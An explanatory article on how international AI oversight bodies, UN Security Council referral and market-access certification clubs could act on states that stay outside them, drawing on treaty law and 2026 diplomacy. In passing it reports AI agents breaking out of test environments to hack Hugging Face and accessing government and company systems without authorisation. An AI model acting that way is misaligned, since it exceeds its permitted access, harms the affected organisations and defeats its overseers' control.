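# International AI oversight bodies and states that do not join them

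## What it means for a state to be outside an international body

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation that sets rules for AI development, checks whether states and companies follow them, or both. No body with the power to inspect AI facilities exists yet. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that every computing cluster above a very high threshold should have to admit something like weapons inspectors, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of a future AI counterpart to the IAEA. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, quotes both. Others would prefer a club of trading partners, a coalition led by the United States and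 China, or no global body at all. States would choose whether to join any such arrangement.

Suppose that a state outside the body hosts a large AI data centre. Members can see the building and the power lines, but they cannot tell whether a company inside is training a model that could help its users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, as they fear. The harm would not stop at the host's border. CeSIA gives this as its main reason for thinking that national regulation falls short, since strict rules in one country do not bind a developer in a laxer one. May the body send inspectors? If the government turns them away, what else can the body do?

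### How a treaty binds a state

Treaty law starts from consent. Most of the rules stand in a treaty about treaties, published in Britain as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). Under its article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a state that is not a party, unless that state consents. The convention treats burdens and benefits differently. An obligation arises only if the outside state accepts it expressly and in writing, whereas the law presumes assent to a right until the state indicates otherwise. So the members of an AI body could write a right to technical help into their treaty for the state with the data centre, but they could not write in a duty to admit inspectors. (There are exceptions to the consent rule, chiefly customary law and the powers of the UN Security Council.)

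Once a state has consented to a treaty and the treaty is in force, the state must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure, which several of the AI proposals rely on.

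Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to it. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature only shows that the state is willing to continue the process, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. Signing does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The state becomes bound when it ratifies the treaty, normally by depositing a document with the treaty's official keeper after its own parliament or government has approved. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal effect, but only if the treaty allows this or all the parties agree. Some states may therefore be outside a body because its members have not let them in.

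Most signatories to the only binding treaty so far on AI in general have not ratified it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so all three were still needed. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force, so the AI convention had no parties.

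Part of the delay in ratification is due to ordinary parliamentary procedure. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests there is also a more political reason. Once the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who describes the convention as "expressive hard law", binding in form but for now working mainly as a signal. On that reading, governments have already gained much of the reputational benefit by signing, and ratification would add little.

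Accepting inspections may be part of joining an international body or a further step. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares security agreements on this point among others. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts "challenge inspections", which another member can request. These may begin within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse them. The START treaties on nuclear arms let the United States and Russia inspect each other without an international inspectorate. A state that has agreed to inspections can still stop them. Russia halted inspections under the last of these treaties in August 2022, months before it announced that it was suspending its participation.

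A state that has joined a treaty can leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no clause on leaving, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it considers that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which relays a report by Al Jazeera. Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) that Iranian members of parliament were debating such an exit in mid-November 2026.

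When Russia's withdrawal from the European anti-torture convention took effect, the convention's monitoring committee lost its mandate in the country. Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025 and ceased to be a party on 1 November 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The committee had in practice lost its access much earlier. *Russia formally leaves Council of Europe's anti-torture convention* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) includes the committee's statement that Russian non-cooperation had prevented a visit while allegations of torture accumulated during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in 2022, so for over four years it was outside the organisation but still subject to one of its treaties. The length of notice would matter a good deal for an AI body, because training a large model takes months. A state on three months' notice could prepare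 a training run while still a member and finish it after leaving.

### The powers a body may hold

States can give an international body very different amounts of power. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest, and its last column is about the state the body wants to act on.

| Power | What the body does | Does it need the target state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | Collects and publishes what it knows about a state's AI development | No, as long as it can get the information from outside. |
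| Set standards | Writes rules, for example on safety tests before release | Not to write them, but a treaty standard binds the state only if the state accepts it. |
| Inspect | Sends people or instruments into a facility | Yes, either in advance through a treaty or for the particular visit. |
| Refer | Reports the state's conduct to another organ, usually the Security Council | No, though the body's own founders must have given it this task. |
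| Order sanctions | Obliges states to cut trade, freeze assets or ban travel | Not at the time: UN members accepted the Security Council's power when they joined the UN. |
| Authorise force | Permits states to take military action | Not at the time, for the same reason. |

No existing body has all six. The IAEA inspects and refers cases, but Wasil and colleagues point out that it has no authority to act against a state directly. It passes information to its members and to the Security Council, which may then impose sanctions or turn to military action. Council sanctions also depend on governments, since each UN member state has to put them into effect at home and report back. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, is lower on the scale. Its participants share practices and agree by consensus on what to control.

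Inspection, in the middle of the table, is the only power that a body cannot exercise at all without the target's agreement, yet the powers above it depend heavily on the evidence that inspectors collect. After an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, IAEA inspectors went in and found violations. They had access because Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the data centre were in a non-member state, an AI body could publish its suspicions and, if its founders allowed, refer the matter to the Security Council, but the Council would have to decide without evidence from inside the building. The body also could not report a breach, because the host had made no commitments. It would have to argue that the data centre was dangerous in itself, which is harder to establish than a breach of a declared limit.

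### What AI development needs

How much pressure members can put on an outsider depends on what the outsider needs from them. A developer needs chips, electricity, skilled people and algorithms to train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Chips are the easiest of the four to withhold. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips, chip-design software, chipmaking machines and components for those machines from China. CeSIA notes that the Netherlands and Japan, which control key points in the supply chain, cooperate in this. Chips also have to be housed together in large numbers, which is why Altman proposed inspecting clusters. Around the time of his 2023 world tour, he thought that perhaps five clusters in the world would pass his threshold, but the number has surely grown since as companies have built more. The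 largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a host needs spare generating capacity and a grid that can deliver it, but many states can build both without anyone's permission.

Skilled people move between countries, so CeSIA counts immigration policy among the national policies with effects abroad. Algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run models, move even more easily, through published papers and with those same people. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), and CeSIA cites a 2023 warning by Pilz and colleagues that such gains may erode any control that relies on compute. A compute threshold that covers every worrying training run in one year may miss some a few years later.

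A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and anyone who holds the file can copy it with almost no effort or expense. An inspector can detect the theft of uranium by comparing a store's accounts with its contents, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Running a copy also takes far less compute than training the model did. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, any state can download them, and no later agreement will get them back. Material accounting, the core of nuclear inspection, therefore has no close equivalent for models that already exist, though it might have one for chips.

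### Three kinds of non-member

Non-members differ in how much their absence matters and in how far members can influence them.

The United States and China currently lead frontier AI development. Unless both join, much of the activity that an oversight body was founded to oversee will fall outside its rules. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, made a similar argument when he defended China's invitation to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading nations. A body's members also have the least leverage over these two states. The United States controls much of the chip supply chain, and China has responded to American export controls by investing more in its own industry. Both can veto any UN Security Council resolution that would impose sanctions or authorize force against them. Neither is bound by the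 Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified and China has not signed.

Other states, such as the United Arab Emirates, do not lead frontier development but could host it. They have land, energy and capital, or can attract them, and they import the chips. The data centre in the opening case is most likely in a state of this kind. Members have some leverage here because they can refuse to sell chips, and if the operator is a company from a member state, its home government can regulate it directly. This leverage weakens as other chip suppliers appear.

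Most states mainly use AI built by others, either paying for online access or running open-weight models. They have little to inspect, and their absence weakens a body less in the short run. They may also be the easiest to bring in. Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA and the chemical weapons body both offer members help with peaceful uses of the technology they oversee, an incentive that should appeal most to states with no frontier industry. But a state in this group can run a stolen or published model, and with enough money and imported chips it can become a host.

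### Three meanings of compliance

When people ask whether an oversight body could make an outside state comply, they may have any of three results in mind.

In the plainest sense, a state is outside an international body if it has not joined. Membership is easy to check because ratification leaves a dated public record. But a state can join and still break the rules. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the world learned of this from defectors because the treaty had no inspectors.

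A state can follow an agreement's rules without participating in it, but without verification other states cannot be sure that it does. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, Moscow and Washington both said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. They may well have done so, but with inspections stopped, each found it harder to confirm that the other had.

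A state or its companies may also change their conduct without joining an international body. The European Union's AI Act shows one likely way this could happen. A foreign company that sells facial recognition systems may find it cheaper to build one version to European standards than to maintain two, and a foreign government may copy the law. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, and CeSIA expects that it could be particularly strong for frontier AI. In the opening case, the operator of the data centre might adopt the body's safety tests to keep its customers in member states, while its government stayed outside and admitted no inspectors. Members might be content with that, but they would still need to know why the conduct had changed. An operator that stops training because it lacks chips looks much the same from outside as one that has accepted a limit, but the operator that lacks chips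 may start again when the next shipment arrives.

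## The case for a UN agency that can refer states to the Security Council

A state that stays outside a new AI treaty will almost always still be a member of the United Nations. This is the main attraction of a UN-anchored body, meaning one that the UN creates or that must formally report to it. All 193 members agreed in article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council could act against a state with a suspicious data centre without that state agreeing to anything new. This would require an agency that can find out how AI is being developed, a rule under which it refers serious cases to the Council, and a Council willing to act under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers sanctions and force.

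Harms from AI have already crossed borders. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI is an American company, and there was no international AI body to which Australia could take the matter. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Security Council the same day that none of its members could contain the threat alone, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

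Council sanctions would also bind the host's suppliers. If only some states refuse to sell the host chips, suppliers elsewhere can fill the order, but a Council embargo would oblige every UN member to stop selling. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is an exception because it is not a UN member. Its government could still follow an embargo voluntarily, as it did when it banned trade with North Korea in 2017.

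Another argument for a UN agency is its legitimacy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, maintains that the UN has the standing to lead because every country is represented there. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports his count that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. A government can dismiss an accusation from its commercial rivals as self-interested, but it would find it harder to dismiss a finding from an agency in which most of the world had a say.

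Any UN member can already bring a dangerous situation to the Security Council's attention under article 35 of the Charter, and the Secretary-General can do so under article 99. An agency would mainly add technical staff, a steady flow of information and a finding that does not come from one government. The IAEA and the Council already divide the work roughly this way.

The veto limits what the Council could do with such a finding. The United States and China can use it to protect other states as well as themselves, so referral would work much better against a host state without a powerful ally than against either of these two leaders in AI. Supporters can reply that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models out of other hands, and that the agency's published findings would have some influence even if a veto blocked the Council. How much the agency could achieve depends largely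 on whether the two countries do share that interest.

### From the first calls to the 2024 report

In May 2023 Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, arguing that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. They suggested that companies begin voluntarily and that individual countries follow, but did not explain what the authority would do about a country that refused.

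Within weeks, in June 2023, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and pointed out that only member states could create one. In July the Council held its first meeting on AI, under a British presidency, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. There he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named three possible models with very different powers. The IAEA sends inspectors, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets technical standards and audits how states oversee air safety, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published science but has no power over anyone.

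He then appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. It instead proposed lighter institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. But it added that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement. Anyone who cites the report in support of an agency has to show that the risks have now reached that point, and supporters in 2026 point to that summer's incidents.

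### The panel and the dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly acted on two of the Advisory Body's proposals by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* describes the resolution as not binding. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* traces the dialogue to agreements that states reached at the Assembly's 2024 session. The dialogue held its launch meeting in September 2025.

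Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members assess existing research and report once a year. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments and others meet in the dialogue to exchange views. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a facility, set a binding standard, refer a state to the Security Council or penalise it. The resolution also limits both to non-military AI, so a data centre run by a defence ministry would be outside their remit.

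The panel can publish findings, the weakest of the powers an oversight body may hold. In September 2026 it described how a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, but it had no right to demand OpenAI's records. In a post welcoming the panel's first thematic brief, Guterres could only encourage experts from AI companies to engage with it (reproduced in Asianet Newsable, 2026). No UN member is an outsider to either body, since the General Assembly created both, but universal participation was easy to achieve because it carries no obligations.

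### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a statement that comes closer to proposing an agency, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They say companies should adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

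The wording is cautious. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to creating an institution. An institution that "enables" verification might employ its own inspectors, as the IAEA does, or it might equally supply methods and instruments for states to check one another. To "convene" states means only to call a meeting, and the text does not specify which states would attend, whether they could decide anything, or whether the Security Council would be involved. It also sets no thresholds, as reported in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

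Nuclear referral usually begins with a state's breach of a commitment, and a non-member has made no such commitment. The Call's trigger is a capability threshold that applies to models, so the institution could in principle call a meeting about a model trained anywhere. It would still have to learn that the model had crossed the threshold. It could test a publicly available model itself, but a model that an outside state kept inside its data centre would be much harder to assess, and the Call has no provision for this.

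The 22 launch signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United Arab Emirates also signed, so at least one plausible host of frontier data centres has endorsed verification in principle, though signing does not oblige it to admit anyone. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

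Its sponsors have been flexible about the form. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reported that Stubb preferred an IAEA-like structure within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it merely for being under the UN's umbrella. It also reported that Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused. This flexibility may attract governments that distrust the UN, but a body founded through the G7 or G20 would have no link to the Security Council unless its founders wrote one in, and most states would have had no part in designing it.

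Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who signed the Call, has separately proposed a global "technological stability" body to help set rules and limits. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says that many analysts expect little from any global standard-setter without American and Chinese backing, and that the countries pushing hardest are mostly consumers of AI. This is a particular problem for a UN agency, because those countries can form a majority in the General Assembly but cannot override a veto in the Security Council.

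### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after the Call, the Council met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI at the request of France, which held its presidency. The Council had discussed AI six times before, according to Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse*. This was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the session. Altman, Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face opened it as guests.

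Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, gives Barrot's own reasons for calling the Security Council meeting. Barrot cites the break-in at Hugging Face and a series of incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without authorisation. He sees models that act outside the limits their designers set as a real threat, and France judged the risk grave enough for the Council to take up. At the meeting, France also argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would place the technology within the Council's remit.

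Before the Security Council can order sanctions under Chapter VII, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A referral system would therefore need an argument that an uncontrolled frontier model can be a threat to the peace. If Council members came to accept that argument, the Council could act against a state that had never made any commitment on AI. The September meeting was a briefing, and it ended without members reaching that conclusion or producing a written agreement.

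France also asked for milder measures than its diagnosis suggested. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported that in August Barrot had called for states to evaluate models before deployment, monitor them afterwards and share information about serious incidents. At the meeting France defended an international framework. On 30 October, after a follow-up video meeting that Stubb and Støre organised, Barrot went a little further and spoke of common rules and mechanisms to ensure compliance with them. Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reports the remark but does not describe the mechanisms.

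China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He also objected to making countries choose sides. China's position is compatible with a UN role, but the reported parts of his speech don't express support for inspectors or referral. The United States opposed any global regulatory body.

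Altman asked for less than he had in 2023. He called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. Xinhua's summary of the speeches, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), includes no request from him for an inspecting authority.

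Amodei asked for more, including narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and systems for states to evaluate frontier capabilities and verify each other's commitments. According to Lautier, Amodei also raised the idea of a speed limit on models' self-improvement, inspired by Cold War arms treaties. Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators with access like a food inspector's, though that offer covers only one company. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* raises the questions of who would appoint such inspectors, what they could see and who could enforce their conclusions.

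Some of the smaller interventions bear more directly on how a UN agency might work. Greece wanted the Council to examine AI's effects on peace and security without taking over from the bodies that write technical rules, which is similar to how the IAEA and the Council divide their work. Latvia suggested an informal group of experts to deepen the Council's work. Such a group would be far easier to create than an agency and might give the Council some ability to judge a case, but it would have no more access to a closed data centre than the scientific panel has.

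### The Bridgetown summit and the next Secretary-General

On 23 November 2026, Guterres hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley. In his address he called on states to develop "within the next year" an inclusive multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He made a softer request at the closing press conference, where he asked member states to "begin discussions" on the framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A state that only attended a first round of talks before November 2027 would have met the closing request but not the deadline in the speech.

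The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, help for countries to put these into practice, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. That oversight would apply to models rather than governments, and the list includes neither referral nor sanctions. Gill said before the summit that the framework is not a treaty or a regulation but a structure on which countries can build their own safety systems. A state could therefore decline to take part without breaking any rule. Guterres told the summit that he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model and wanted national approaches that work together, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

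The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The hosts' closing statement is a political appeal with no firm financial pledges, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The most coercive ideas at the summit lay outside the UN framework and depended on neither the Security Council nor the consent of a developer's home state. Mottley said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off the models it buys, as a condition of sale. French President Emmanuel Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets.

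Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will be Secretary-General for almost all of his year. He said he would advise his successor to make AI a priority, but on 24 November states had yet to choose one, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The next Secretary-General will hold the article 99 power to bring AI threats to the Security Council. But the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so a candidate who campaigned for an AI agency would need the United States not to block the appointment.

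### What the proposals provide for outsiders

The table compares the proposals by the powers they include. For the speeches to the Council, it covers what the press reported.

| Proposal | Inspection or verification | Referral to the Security Council | Coercive power | States that do not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders, 2023 | Inspections, audits and tests | None | Limits on deployment, but no means of imposing them on a state that refuses | No provision |
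| Guterres, 2023 | Only by analogy with the IAEA | Only by analogy with the IAEA | None stated | No provision |
| Advisory Body, 2024 | Perhaps later, if risks grow | None specified | Perhaps later, if risks grow | No provision |
| Scientific panel and dialogue | None | None | None | Open to all UN members |
| Call for Control, 2026 | An institution to "enable verification" | None, though it would convene states | None | No provision |
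| France, 2026 | Evaluation and monitoring of models | None | Unspecified mechanisms to ensure compliance | No provision |
| China, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | No provision reported |
| Altman, 2026 | Common measurement and risk standards | None reported | None reported | No provision reported |
| Amodei, 2026 | Verification between states, and evaluators inside Anthropic | None reported | None reported | Narrow agreements that all countries could support |
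| Bridgetown framework, 2026 | Independent evaluation of advanced models | None | None | Each country keeps its own approach |

None of the proposals expressly gives an agency the power to refer a state to the Security Council. The comparison with the IAEA implies this power, since the IAEA can make such referrals, but the politicians who make the comparison have not spelled it out. They may be leaving the hardest clause for later, or they may want the IAEA's prestige and technical staff without its link to the Council. One can argue for a referral power from the UN Charter and the IAEA's example, but no government has yet formally proposed it.

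Drafters who want the agency to refer states would first have to decide how to found it, and each route treats non-members differently. If states found it by treaty, as they did the IAEA, only those that join must admit inspectors, but the treaty can instruct the agency to report on non-members too. A General Assembly resolution needs no treaty, cannot be vetoed, and could include every UN member from the start. However, the Assembly can generally only make recommendations, so the agency would need a state's invitation to inspect it. The Security Council could found the agency under Chapter VII and oblige all UN members to cooperate. This comes closest to removing the problem of non-members, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

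A mixed design seems more plausible than any of these alone. A treaty would provide routine inspections for the states that accept them. If a state did not, the agency would collect what information it could from outside, publish it and refer the matter to the Security Council, which could then order the state to open its data centre. The Council has ordered a state to accept inspectors before. In 1991 it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. But Iraq had just lost a war, and all five permanent members voted for the resolution.

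## The case for a club of states that controls access to its markets

The Security Council can order a state to open a data centre to inspectors only if no permanent member objects. States that buy what the data centre produces can more simply stop buying until the host government shows that it regulates AI to an agreed standard. The host may refuse, but the buyers do not need its consent to decide what enters their own territory. This approach also shifts the burden of proof to the host. The Council would want evidence that the data centre was dangerous, which is hard to get from outside, whereas a buyer's market authority would only need to know that the host had no certificate showing that it met the standard.

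In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states whose regulation of civilian AI meets international standards. They use the word "club" only for a group of aligned countries that sets standards for itself, and they want the IAIO to be open to any state that qualifies. But the IAIO would still work like a club in the ordinary sense, because only the states it admits would benefit from free trade in AI. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start the IAIO.

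### How certification would work

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then audit each state that wanted a certificate to check that it had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Participating states would pass domestic laws banning imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions, a form of pressure that the United States and its allies already use against China.

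The ban would be weak if each participating state could leave enforcement to the others. A government whose companies liked a cheap foreign product would be tempted to let it in. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which a state must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Enforcement then becomes the default, and a government has to make a political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to loosen their rules one after another.

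The IAIO would certify states rather than companies, mainly to protect commercial and military secrets. A regulator may need to see a developer's algorithms and training methods to judge whether a model is safe, and rival governments would want the same information. Only the home regulator would deal with the company, so international staff would learn much less. The home regulator could also act on a breach at once, without a referral to the Security Council.

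The drawback is that the IAIO would observe most of the regulator's work only indirectly. A government could pass strict laws but enforce them leniently against its own leading company. Trager and colleagues offer partial remedies. Auditors could assess the results of regulation as well as the laws, the IAIO could track where AI chips are and who owns them, and individual states could also run their own checks.

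Trager and colleagues sketch a plan in which a certified state would license models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Before training, the developer would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The regulator could check that the training ran on the declared hardware. The developer would also need a licence to operate, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. The state would also make developers liable for harm. These thresholds were examples from 2023,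 and regulators would be expected to adjust them as algorithms improve.

The plan borrows from three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes its audits of how well states meet its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment against the same standards, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short.
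- The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from a state that does not comply.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, though researchers disagree about how much this reduces the crime.

The three bodies issue judgements and leave any punishment to national authorities. China also recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the aviation body's minimum standards, so rivals can use the same standard without trusting each other much.

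### A company from an uncertified state

Suppose a company has trained a model in the data centre from the opening case, whose host state has no certificate. The company has built the model into accounting software and wants to sell subscriptions in a participating state.

Because the IAIO certifies only states, the company's model might pass every safety test and still be barred. The company could move its training to a certified state and submit to licensing there, or rebuild the software on a model that someone else trained in a certified state. Whether this would be enough depends on the wording of the import rule, and Trager and colleagues give two versions. One bars only products whose development involved AI trained in an uncertified state, so the rebuilt software would pass. The other requires every jurisdiction in the supply chain to hold a certificate, so the software would fail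 as long as the company wrote it at home. Under either version, the company could still sell the original software at home and in other uncertified states.

An uncertified state's government has to weigh its company's lost sales against the cost of a licensing system. The company would probably press for stricter regulation at home, since it now has a commercial reason to want it. If the government decided to comply but had no technical staff, it could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. Instead of complying, it could retaliate against the participating states' exports or look for customers in other uncertified states, which might in time form a rival bloc.

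How strongly a government feels this pressure depends on what its companies sell abroad. A state that relies on renting out computing power to foreign customers could hardly ignore the loss of large markets, while one with a big home market could hold out for longer. A government that trains a model for its own army or intelligence service doesn't sell it, and the plan covers only civilian AI. An import ban is therefore least effective against secret state projects, which members may fear most.

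A market regulator in the participating state would have to police this sale, because customers reach the software online and no goods cross the border for customs officers to inspect. The regulator would have to ask the seller which models the product used and where they were trained, compare the answers with the IAIO's list, and decide whether to believe them. It could fine a seller that had an office in the country. If the seller had no office there, the regulator might have to order app stores or payment firms to cut the product off. Customs would matter more for physical goods, such as a car with a built-in voice assistant, since an importer could file a declaration at the port.

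### Macron's proposal and the Paris Call

Macron's proposal at the Bridgetown summit was less demanding. It would make acceptance of the Paris Call a condition of market access. The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety and security that he launched two weeks before the summit, on 9 November 2026, at a meeting of around 50 leaders, executives and researchers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states among the first signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies signed with them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

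According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), signatory developers promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together, the signatories are to set up a common evaluation framework and publish the non-sensitive results.

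These promises are currently too loose to serve as a test for market entry. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué gives no timetable and no system of sanctions. CeSIA, the French safety centre, complained that the Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. A market authority could check whether a company had signed, but it could not bar a signatory for breaking its promises until someone had turned the principles into requirements and appointed a body to test for them. France also could not impose such a condition alone, because the European Union makes trade policy for its members.

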